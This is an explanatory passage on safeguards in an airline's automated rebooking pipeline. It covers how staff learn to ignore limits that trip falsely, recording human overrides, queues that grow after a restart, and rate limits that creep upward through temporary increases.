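Staff learn to ignore a limit that often trips falsely. Suppose the airline's 8,000-passenger threshold trips 20 times in a year, 19 times for real storms and once for a faulty feed. Approving every list unread would be right 95% of the time, so a manager will probably approve the faulty one too. Raising the threshold would reduce the false trips but let larger errors through. Relying more on the comparison with the airline's own record would be better, because a large storm doesn't cause a mismatch.

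If controllers override the same limit in most storms, the pipeline is in practice running without it. The airline should record who overrode each limit, why, and how long they looked at the evidence first, since an override after three seconds suggests habit. If the reasons are usually good, the limit is measuring the wrong thing or the confirmed lane is too slow.

Another warning sign is a queue that grows after a restart. For example, the airline may release 600 waiting rebookings and receive 700 new requests, partly from passengers whose seat holds expired during the pause. The incident leader should stop releasing batches and find out where the new requests come from.

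Limits can also rise gradually without anyone reviewing them. If managers double the 2-a-second limit in each of three busy storms and never lower it again, it reaches 16 a second. A ten-minute fault could then cause 9,600 rebookings instead of 1,200. Snyk points out that tired reviewers, operational pressure and the cost of review favour more automatic approval, and that few measures favour less of it until after the first major incident. A temporary increase should therefore expire when the storm ends. Before making one permanent, the airline should repeat the replay and timing tests, and someone who isn't responsible for clearing the queue should approve the change.
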